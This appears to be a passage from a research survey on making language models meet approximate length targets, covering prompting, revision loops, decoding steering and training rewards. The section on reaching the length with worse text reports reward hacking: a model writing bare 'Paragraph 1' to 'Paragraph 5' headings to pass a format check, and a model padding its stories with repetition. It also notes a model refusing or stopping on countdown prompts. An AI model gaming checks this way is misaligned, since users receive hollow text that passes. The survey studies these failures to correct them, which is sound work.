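A related method converts the target into a unit the model handles better. Retkowski and Waibel found that Llama's summaries had about 6.3 characters per word, so they replaced a request for 300 characters with one for 48 words. The share of summaries within 10% of 300 characters rose from 24% to 66%. A 48-word request wouldn't be safe for an online form with a 300-character limit, because the summaries averaged 293 characters and roughly four in ten would probably have run over. A request for about 40 words would leave more room.

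### Checking the answer and revising it

A program can count the words in an answer and, only if the length is unacceptable, have the model write a new answer or revise the existing one.

Retkowski and Waibel tested both sampling and revision. For sampling, they generated up to eight summaries of each transcript and kept the one closest to the target length. For revision, they gave the model its summary and the original transcript and asked for a version of the right length, repeating this up to five times while the result was still more than 10% off.

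| Method | Within 10% at 100 words | At 150 words | At 200 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 84% | 57% | 29% |
| Best of three answers | 99% | 84% | 53% |
| Best of eight answers | 100% | 95% | 74% |
| One answer, up to one revision | 99% | 93% | 57% |
| One answer, up to five revisions | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Sampling several answers works well when a good share of them already comply. At 200 words, it did worse than the 29% success rate for single answers would suggest. If each answer had succeeded independently at that rate, at least one of eight would have complied 93% of the time, but the observed figure was 74%. For some transcripts, the model evidently kept producing summaries of the wrong length.

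Revision also took fewer model calls, because the model revised only the summaries that failed. At 200 words, allowing up to five revisions took an average of 2.7 calls, including the first. Sampling up to eight summaries and stopping at the first success would have taken 4.1 calls and succeeded less often. At 150 words, a single round of revision raised compliance from 56% to 93% with an average of 1.44 calls.

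Combining the methods works better still. With the adjusted target, the best of three summaries was within 10% of 200 words 83% of the time, compared with 53% without the adjustment.

GPT-4o judged the sampled and revised summaries about as good as the originals, preferring them 50.3% and 50.8% of the time, respectively. Quality may drop more on other tasks. When Yuan had two small models rewrite whole answers to meet requirements the answers had missed, far fewer of the answers remained usable. It is safer to ask for a specific change, such as one more relevant point, and to tell the model to leave the rest unchanged.

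In a chat, the user can do this by hand with a message such as "This has 247 words. Add one relevant point to bring it to between 270 and 330, and keep the rest." In Chinese, it could be 这篇有247字，请补充一点内容，改到270到330字，其余不变. A program can do the same with the counting function given earlier:

```python
def write_to_length(ask, request, low, high, revisions=2):
    text = ask(request)
    for _ in range(revisions):
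        n = count(text)
        if low <= n <= high:
            break
        text = ask(
            f"{request}\n\nThis draft has {n} words:\n\n{text}\n\n"
            f"Change it as little as possible so that it has between "
            f"{low} and {high} words. Return only the text."
        )
    return text, count(text)
```

`ask` stands for any function that sends a prompt to the model and returns the answer. For Chinese, the message should be in Chinese and give the range in characters. The function also returns the final count, so the program can flag texts that are still outside the range.

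Revision of this kind can fix both misreading and miscounting. The program does the counting, and the message states the acceptable range.

### Counting in the prompt

A prompt can make the model count in its own output, as an alternative to checking the length afterwards. Two published methods do this, and both have been tested only on requests for an exact length.

#### Plan-and-Write

Akinfaderin and colleagues first ask the model for a draft with a number beside every word, then for the same words as ordinary paragraphs. In a second version, the model writes an outline and a draft, which it then expands while counting. They compared both versions with two plain prompts, using six models and eight target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. The models summarized the same document each time, with five attempts for each combination of prompt, model and target length.

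The table shows each model's average miss with the better of the two plain prompts and the better of the two counting prompts.

| Model | Plain prompt | Counting prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% |

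Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement is clearly larger than chance would likely produce, and even that is only about two standard errors. Choosing the better prompt after seeing the results also makes both columns look better than they should.

The method did worse on stories. For a story about a boy who finds a magical book, the plain prompt came closer to the target for five of the six models. One model's average miss rose from 20% to 84% with the counting prompt. A street-tree article is between a summary and a story, so neither result clearly applies to it.

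The extra tokens and time that counting requires are also uncertain. In a separate test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the counting prompt used only 2% more tokens but took 57% longer, without making the length noticeably more accurate. Most of the total tokens probably came from the source document. Numbering every word of a 300-word draft would add at least 600 tokens, far more than the average increase of 132, so the model may have skipped much of the counting.

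#### Countdown markers

Xie and Lee have the model write a falling number before every word in English or every character in Chinese. For a target of five, the output might look like this:

`<5>Street <4>trees <3>cool <2>hot <1>pavements. <0>`

`<5>行<4>道<3>树<2>降<1>温。<0>`

The Chinese example means "street trees lower the temperature". The model doesn't have to track how much it has written, because the most recent marker shows how much is left. Each marker is one lower than the one before it, because models count even short stretches of text unreliably. A program deletes the markers afterward.

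Xie and Lee tested eleven models. When they asked GPT-4.1 to write on any topic in an exact number of words, from 1 to 1,000, the countdown raised the share of answers with the exact length from 2% to 94%. When they set the length in Chinese characters, the share rose from 2% to 54%, and the average error fell from 19% to 2%.

But the countdown made some models much worse at hitting the requested length. In English, o4-mini, a reasoning model, missed by an average of 4% with a plain request and 48% with the countdown. In Chinese, its average miss rose from 4% to 76%. Xie and Lee found that o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers, possibly because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its reasoning.

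The countdown also lowered the average score a judging model gave GPT-4.1's answers on a set of varied instructions, from 4.84 to 4.06. The score rose to 5.33 when the model wrote a free draft first, then rewrote it with the countdown. This produces even more text than the countdown alone, which already makes an answer several times longer in tokens because each marker usually takes more than one.

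Most of this effort would be wasted on an approximate request, because a user who wants around 300 words gains nothing when 296 becomes 300. On those varied instructions, GPT-4.1's answers without the countdown missed the exact length by an average of only 6.3%. The countdown reduced that to 1.2% and raised the share of exactly correct answers from 10% to 75%. The abstract puts that share above 95%, which conflicts with the detailed results.

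### Counting inside the reasoning

The user can prompt a reasoning model to write a draft in its reasoning, number the words and adjust the draft's length before answering, so the reader never sees the count. On some services, a developer can also raise the "effort" setting, which lets the model reason for longer.

o4-mini's results in Xie and Lee's test show how well this can work. With a plain request and no instructions on how to count, 42% of its English answers and 72% of its Chinese ones had exactly the requested length. No other model came close in Chinese with a plain request. The nearest was DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, with 39%.

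However, reasoning doesn't guarantee good length control. DeepSeek-R1 missed the requested length by 12% on average in Chinese but by 139% in English. Turning on reasoning raised the share of Qwen3-32B's English answers that were exactly the right length from 0.6% to 5.6%, but its average miss also grew, from 49% to 68%. Claude Opus 4.6's average miss also grew with reasoning in the token-based test by Zhang, Yang and colleagues.

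Longer reasoning also takes time and adds expense. For a 300-word answer, the model may write two full drafts and a numbered count. A separate program should check the length in any case, and revising only the answers that fail may be cheaper than using longer reasoning for every answer.

### Giving the model a word counter

Many current models can run code or call tools, so they can use a word counter to check a draft, revise it and check again before answering. No known study measures how much this helps current models with requests for around 300 words.

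The counter in the test for misreading returned only the word count, so a model that treats "around 300" as a maximum could still stop at 247. To correct the length, the tool should return the acceptable range along with the count, such as "247 words; the acceptable range is 270 to 330".

A simple counting tool can be wasteful because the model has to write the whole text once for the tool and again for the user. If the draft needs one revision, the model writes the text three times. The software can avoid the last copy by sending the user the draft that passed the check.

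#### Feeding counts back during writing

The closest published evidence is from Xiao and colleagues, who inserted running counts between sentences. Their prompt explains what the counts mean, so the model can adjust the remaining text as it writes.

With targets of 100 to 400 words, this raised the share of Qwen3-8B's government-report summaries within 10 words of the target from 6% to 48%. Their average quality score barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.93. On open questions from the internet, the average difference from the target length fell from 46 words to 21, but quality dropped from 8.06 to 7.50. Xiao and colleagues observed that the model sometimes gave a worse answer in order to reach the target length. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised quality to 7.85 and kept the improvement in length.

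The method needs software that can interrupt the model and insert text, which is easy with an open model but harder through many commercial services. It also disrupts batching, in which a server handles many users' requests together, so it could slow down a large service. The inserted counts correct only miscounting, so the prompt should also state the range.

### Steering the choice of tokens

The most demanding method leaves the writing model unchanged but adds a second model to guide it. The second model, the Length Value Model of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, estimates after each token how much text remains.

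They train it on answers that the writing model has already produced. If an answer has L tokens, then after t of them the training value is

G = −(1 − γ^(L − t))

where γ is slightly below 1. The value is close to 0 near the end of an answer and approaches −1 when a lot of text remains. With γ at 0.997, for example, 100 remaining tokens give −0.26, 200 give −0.45 and 400 give −0.70. This keeps very long answers from dominating the training.

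As the model writes, the software takes the 15 most likely next tokens, and the second model estimates the value after each one. The software picks the token whose value best matches the length still needed. Suppose an answer needs 200 more tokens, so the ideal value is −0.45. If the estimate is −0.26 after "Finally" and −0.47 after "Another", the software picks "Another", because "Finally" would probably end the answer about 100 tokens too soon.

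The method avoids most misreadings of the target because the software receives it as a number and doesn't rely on the model's interpretation of "around". The software counts tokens, so a target in words has to be converted first. Retkowski and Waibel measured 1.2 tokens per word in Llama's longer summaries, and at that rate 300 words would be about 360 tokens.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared their method with others on Qwen2.5-7B, using the exact requests from their token-based test. For counts during writing, a call means one segment of the answer. In the other rows, it means a complete answer or revision.

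| Method | Calls | Average miss | Length Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown markers | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Best of eight answers | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Length Value Model | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Counts during writing | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision with the Length Value Model | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to countdown markers, because words and characters have visible boundaries and tokens don't. It also can't show how the methods would rank at 300 words. But it supports the earlier finding that revision corrects length better than sampling. With two calls, repeated revision missed the target length by 20% on average, less than the best of eight answers did.

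The Length Value Model's result is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate test that varied the number of candidate tokens, the average miss was 26.5% with 15 candidates, not 44%, although the Length Score was almost the same. With 128 candidates, the average miss fell to 18.5%.

A user also has to train the second model, run it alongside the first and have access to the writing model's token probabilities. Answers took 4.55 times as long to generate when the second model checked every token, and 1.9 times as long when it skipped the steps where the writing model was already confident. The second model may not work with a writing model other than the one it learned from. Most of the quality checks used maths problems. In one, steering towards shorter answers cut the average length from 637 tokens to 392 and the share of correct answers from 56% to 51%. This is weak evidence of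 how a steered article would read.

### What is worth doing for around 300 words

The right remedy depends on how often the request will recur and how much it matters if the response misses the target length. The table is for a target of around 300 words and a tolerance of 10%.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Corrects misreading | Corrects miscounting | When it is worth it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
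| State a range | None | Usually | No | Always worth trying first |
| Calibrate the target | About 20 test answers per target | On average | On average | The same kind of request recurs and the miss is large |
| Count and revise | Less than one extra call for most models | Yes, if the message gives the range | Yes | The length matters |
| Numbered draft or countdown | Several times as much text | No | For some models | Almost never |
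| Longer reasoning | More time and tokens | No | For some models | The task needs reasoning anyway |
| Word counter as a tool | One or more extra drafts | Only if the tool returns the range | Yes | The model already uses tools |
| Counts during writing | Special software, slower batching | No | Partly | Someone runs an open model at scale |
| Length Value Model | A second model, 1.9 times the time | Mostly | Partly | Not for this purpose |

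For one article, the user can state the range, check the count in a word processor and ask for one revision if the count falls outside the range. If the text is 262 words and reads well, it may be better to leave it alone, because the 10% tolerance is only a convention and an unnecessary revision can add padding.

For a service that writes thousands of such texts, it makes sense to calibrate the target first if the average is clearly off, and then revise only the failures. If 70% of texts pass the first time and one revision fixes four-fifths of the rest, 94% comply, with an average of 1.3 calls per text. A countdown would make every text take several times longer to generate, including the 70% that already passed.

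Stricter methods make sense when the user needs an exact number. If a form rejects anything over 300 characters, a program should enforce the limit, and the prompt should ask for a length well below it. A countdown or repeated revision may justify the extra computation for a contest that requires exactly 300 words, but someone who asks for "around 300" has already accepted an approximate length, which takes less computation.

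## Training a model to keep to a length

Developers can also train a model to follow length instructions, so that users don't have to correct its answers. Training needs a rule for which answers are better, and that rule defines the right length. Most published methods use an upper limit or an exact number. These methods have made small models follow length instructions much more accurately, but they don't teach a model how much leeway it has when asked for "around" a given length.

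### Earlier methods

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* turns each pair of answers in ordinary preference data into two training examples by adding "using N words or less" to the prompt. In the first, both answers meet the limit, so the one people preferred is still marked as better. In the second, only the shorter answer meets the limit, so it is marked as better even if people preferred the longer one.

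Suppose people preferred a 340-word answer to a 220-word one. That ranking stands under a limit of 350 words but is reversed under a limit of 300, which only the shorter answer meets. The reversed ranking would be wrong for "around 300 words", because the 340-word answer is 40 words from the target and the 220-word answer is 80 words away.

After ordinary preference training, Llama-2-70B exceeded the length limit in 65.8% of its answers. Training with the added limits cut this to 7.1%. The rate stayed below 10% even when the researchers cut the test limits to a tenth, which put nearly all of them under 50 words. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also exceeded its limits less often, even though its average answer grew from 143 to 161 words.

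All the added instructions used the same sentence to set a maximum length. A model trained this way could learn to treat any number as a maximum, which would produce the misreading of "around 300" described earlier. No known study has tested for this side effect.

*Ruler* (2024) adds nine tokens to a model's vocabulary, each standing for a length. The researchers searched existing datasets for answers of those lengths and put the matching token in front of each one. The token for 300 words, for example, comes before 10,333 answers of 295 to 304 words. When a user asks for 300 words, the software starts the answer with that token.

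Across six models, the share of answers within the precise range rose by an average of 28 percentage points. Results at individual targets were less consistent. On a second set of questions with a target of 300 words, the share of answers between 201 and 400 words rose from 77% to 90% for Llama-3-8B but fell from 77% to 64% for Gemma-7B. At 700 words, where the training data had only 497 examples, Llama-3-8B got worse. The baselines were the developers' own chat models, which had different training data, so the tokens may not explain all of the change. The method also has no token for a target such as 340 words.

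*PositionID* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trained Yi-6B-Chat on a mixture of ordinary answers and answers with a number after every word. A background instruction specified which kind to write, so the model could learn to count from the numbered answers but give users ordinary ones. Its average error fell from 58.2 words to 53.8. Training on the ordinary answers alone gave 57.9, so the numbering reduced the error by about four words. The error in paragraphs rose from 5.9 to 6.8 with either kind of training.

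### LARFT

*LARFT*, from March 2026, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes those closest to the target length more likely.

The 8,732 training prompts are in English and Chinese, with targets from 10 to 4,000 words or characters. The researchers started with about 1.5 million answers from DeepSeek-R1, removed unsuitable tasks such as code and poetry, and had GPT-4.1 add a length request that matched the existing answer. They instructed GPT-4.1 to use only exact lengths and to convert any length request already in the prompt to an exact one. A prompt that said "around 300 words" would therefore have lost the word "around" before training.

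#### The reward

For a target T and an answer of L words, the reward is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − T| ÷ T).

With a target of 300 words, an answer of 240 or 360 words gets a reward of 1 − 60 ÷ 300, or 0.8. An answer of 297 words gets 0.99, and one of 600 words or more gets zero. The reward doesn't measure quality, but the training discards answers that repeat themselves excessively and includes a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

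Training uses GRPO, the method described earlier. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, tiny misses can matter as much as large ones.

| Lengths of the four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240, 290, 310, 360 | 0.80, 0.97, 0.97, 0.80 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| 295, 298, 302, 305 | 0.983, 0.993, 0.993, 0.983 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

Someone who asked for around 300 words would accept every answer in the second row, but training discourages the answers of 295 and 305 words as strongly as those of 240 and 360 words in the first row.

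#### Learning to recognise length

*LARFT* adds a second task, which trains the model to give the correct word count when shown an answer it has just written. Answers that miss their target length are still useful for this task, because each is a valid example of its actual length. The weight of this task starts at 0.01 and falls to zero by the end of training.

The table compares the untrained models, training with the length reward alone, and the full method. The left half gives the average miss on *LIFEBENCH* for targets under 4,000. The right half gives the average error in words on Wang and colleagues' test, which mostly has targets under 500.

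| Model | Miss, untrained | Reward only | Full method | Error in words, untrained | Reward only | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 31% | 20% | 28.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 17% | 11% | 24.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 22% | 18% | 11.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 20% | 13% | 12.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

On the third benchmark, LongBench-Write, which tests longer texts, the full method raised length scores from 58–79 to 88–97 out of 100. It scored 0.5 to 4.4 points higher than using the reward alone.

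These are large gains for small models. An 11% miss on a 300-word request would be about 32 words, just outside a 10% tolerance. The paper's *LIFEBENCH* Length Scores add little to the average misses, because 26 of the 28 equal 100 × e^(−2 × average miss) to within rounding. They seem to be calculated directly from those averages, without the original benchmark's heavier penalty for answers that are too short, and so aren't comparable with the original scores.

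Training on the recognition task alone barely changed the models' scores. Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the researchers applied the length reward afterwards, the models scored an average of 3.9 points higher than with the reward alone. Practice at counting finished texts therefore seems to help only when the model is also trained to use that skill while writing.

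The paper also reports that a linear probe could predict an answer's final length from the first token more accurately after the full training. This is weaker evidence of better planning than it seems, because a model that follows its targets closely writes answers near the length requested in the prompt. A probe that only picks up the requested length will therefore predict the final length well.

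Training the model to imitate good examples worked much worse than rewarding its good attempts. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to copy the answers in their dataset, its average miss on *LIFEBENCH* rose from 31% to 60%. Their versions of *Ruler* and *PositionID* had average misses of 57% and 58%. Those methods had produced better results in their original tests, which used different training data and mostly shorter targets.

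#### What the training cost

The full method didn't obviously harm the writing. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, scored the long texts 3.5 to 5.9 points higher for quality for three models and 0.5 lower for Llama-3.1-8B. With the length reward alone, quality scores fell for three of the four models.

Llama-3.1-8B got worse at other tasks. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.5% to 74.5%, and its score on the instruction-following test by Zhou and colleagues fell from 85.9 to 81.4. According to the paper's text, the largest drop in knowledge, maths and science was about two points, but this contradicts its own maths result, a drop of eight points. The two Qwen models' scores changed much less.

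### Lengths, units and languages outside the training

*LARFT* tests only target lengths within its training range, while *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tests beyond its own. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 writing prompts, each paired with a published story of 1,000 to 3,996 words, then asked the model for stories of up to 12,000 words. The reward combines a judging model's score for story quality with penalties for repetition and for missing the target length. Each group of the model's attempts also includes the published human story as a high-scoring example.

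The table gives the average length divided by the requested length, and a quality score from GPT-5.4 on a scale from −159 to 108. Each row covers 30 prompts.

| Words requested | Length ratio before | After | Quality before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000–2,000 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 40.9 | 57.7 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 33.1 | 55.8 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 31.3 | 58.6 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
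| 6,000–8,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 | −1.2 | 45.7 |
| 8,000–12,000 | 0.88 | 0.72 | −11.8 | 44.1 |

Within the trained range, the ratio averages 0.99, but only because answers that were too long for the shortest requests offset answers that were too short for the longest. The training seems to have given the model a habitual length. If we use the midpoints of the first and third ranges as targets, the mixture formula from the section on causes gives a weight of about 0.78 on the request and a habitual length of about 2,100 words, compared with an average of 2,387 words in the training stories.

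For requests beyond 4,000 words, the trained model fell further short than the original, but its stories remained far better. A test of length alone would favor the original model, even though its longest stories were the least coherent. The comparison at 8,000–12,000 words is also slightly unfair, because the trained model was limited to 14,336 tokens and the original to 32,768. At 1.2 tokens per word, a 12,000-word story would need about 14,400 tokens. But this limit can't explain the shortfall at 6,000–8,000 words. The results come from a single training run, and all the stories are in English.

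Much less is known about other units and languages. *LARFT* trains on both English words and Chinese characters, but its results combine the two, so they can't show whether training removes the tendency to write too much in Chinese. No known study trains a model on word targets and then tests it on characters.

### Reaching the length with worse text

A model rewarded for passing a check may find an easy way to pass it. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives an example from a model trained on checkable instructions. When asked to measure a pen in centimetres and respond in five paragraphs, the model wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to "Paragraph 5".

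Models can exploit word counts in similar ways. The counting pattern printed in *LARFT* counts a standalone hyphen as a word, so each bullet in a list can add one to the count. Repetition is a larger risk, so *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a method for training models to write very long texts, penalises it. The method also puts the scores for length, format and quality on the same scale so that length can't dominate. Even so, when Rajendhran and colleagues asked the resulting model for stories of 1,000 to 4,000 words, it wrote about three times the requested length, with heavy repetition.

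Judging the quality of the text separately from its compliance is therefore essential. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, scores instruction following by compliance alone. To protect quality, the paper's training method, CALIF, also considers how probable the answer is for that prompt when it rewards compliance.

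A length reward can also conflict with a quality reward. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.6 on the paper's benchmark with the length reward, compared with 149 tokens and 67.0 without it. The runs without the length reward were preliminary, and the scores don't show how much of the difference came from useful content and how much from a judge's preference for longer text.

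### Rewards for an approximate request

A reward that is highest at exactly the target length makes no distinction between "around 300 words" and "exactly 300 words". *LARFT* uses such a reward, and so does *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025). The reward in the second paper is e raised to the power of minus the relative deviation from the target, so when the target is 300 words, outputs of 240 and 360 words both score 0.82.

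When a user asks for about 300 words, exactly 300 is the safest length, so a length reward that peaks there isn't a serious problem on its own. It becomes one when the reward also includes quality. Suppose a judging model gives a 318-word draft 0.80 and a 300-word draft 0.78. *LARFT*'s length reward adds 0.94 to the first and 1.00 to the second, for totals of 1.74 and 1.78. Training then favours the slightly worse draft because of an 18-word difference that the user didn't care about.

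A reward with a tolerance avoids this. The following formula is an illustration, and no published study has tested it. Let d be the number of words by which an answer falls outside the accepted range, or zero if it falls inside. Then

R = max(0, 1 − 5 × d ÷ T).

For a range of 270 to 330 words, both drafts get a length reward of 1, and the better one scores 1.80 to the other's 1.78. The table compares this reward with *LARFT*'s and with a pass-or-fail reward for "at most 300 words".

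| Length | At most 300 | *LARFT*'s reward | Reward with a tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 270 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 330 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 360 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If all the answers in a GRPO group fall within the range, their length rewards are equal and their total rewards differ only by quality. The reward still favors an average length near the middle of the range, because lengths vary and an average near the edge puts more answers outside it. With a standard deviation of 15 words, moving the average from 300 to 272 cuts the share of answers within the range from about 95% to about 55%. *How2Everything* is consistent with this: its reward gives full credit to anything within 20% of the reference length, and the two Qwen models trained with it averaged 100% and 101% of that length.

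#### Published tolerances at 300 words

Some existing methods reward a range of lengths, but their settings suit much longer texts. *POLARIS* applies no length penalty from 15% below the target to 25% above it, so a 3,000-word story can have 2,550 to 3,750 words. However, the range always extends at least 350 words below the target and 600 above it. At a target of 300 words, no answer of up to 900 words would receive a length penalty, and the only limit on short answers would be a separate rule against nearly empty ones, which applies below 150 words.

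Within its length range, *POLARIS* multiplies the reward by the square root of the ratio of the answer's length to the target. This is meant to offset the judge's tendency to find fewer faults in short stories. If two stories would otherwise earn the same positive reward, the one with 3,750 words gets about 21% more than the one with 2,550.

*ACE-RL* (2025) uses a model to predict the acceptable length range from each instruction, in words for English and characters for Chinese. The range could be wider for "around 300" than for "exactly 300". But both ends must be multiples of 100, so the narrowest range with room on both sides of 300 is 200 to 400, a tolerance of 33% either way. Smaller steps would make the predicted ranges more useful for short texts.

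#### Teaching the difference between "around" and "exactly"

The training prompts matter as much as the reward formula. If every prompt uses "around" and the reward allows a 10% deviation, the model may learn that any requested length allows the same deviation. It needs to be trained on the same tasks with "exactly 300", "at most 300" and "around 300", each with its own reward. The Chinese equivalents are 正好300字, 不超过300字 and 300字左右.

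Some training data already include approximate requests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes training on 60,000 to 100,000 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Some of these instructions are of types used in Zhou and colleagues' test, which include "around N words". The reward is a weighted sum over all the instructions in a prompt, so it can combine a length check with requirements on format or keywords. The model then learns what "around" means partly from the tolerance the checking program uses. A developer who sets that tolerance at 10% is teaching a convention, and should check it against the ranges that English and Chinese readers accept.
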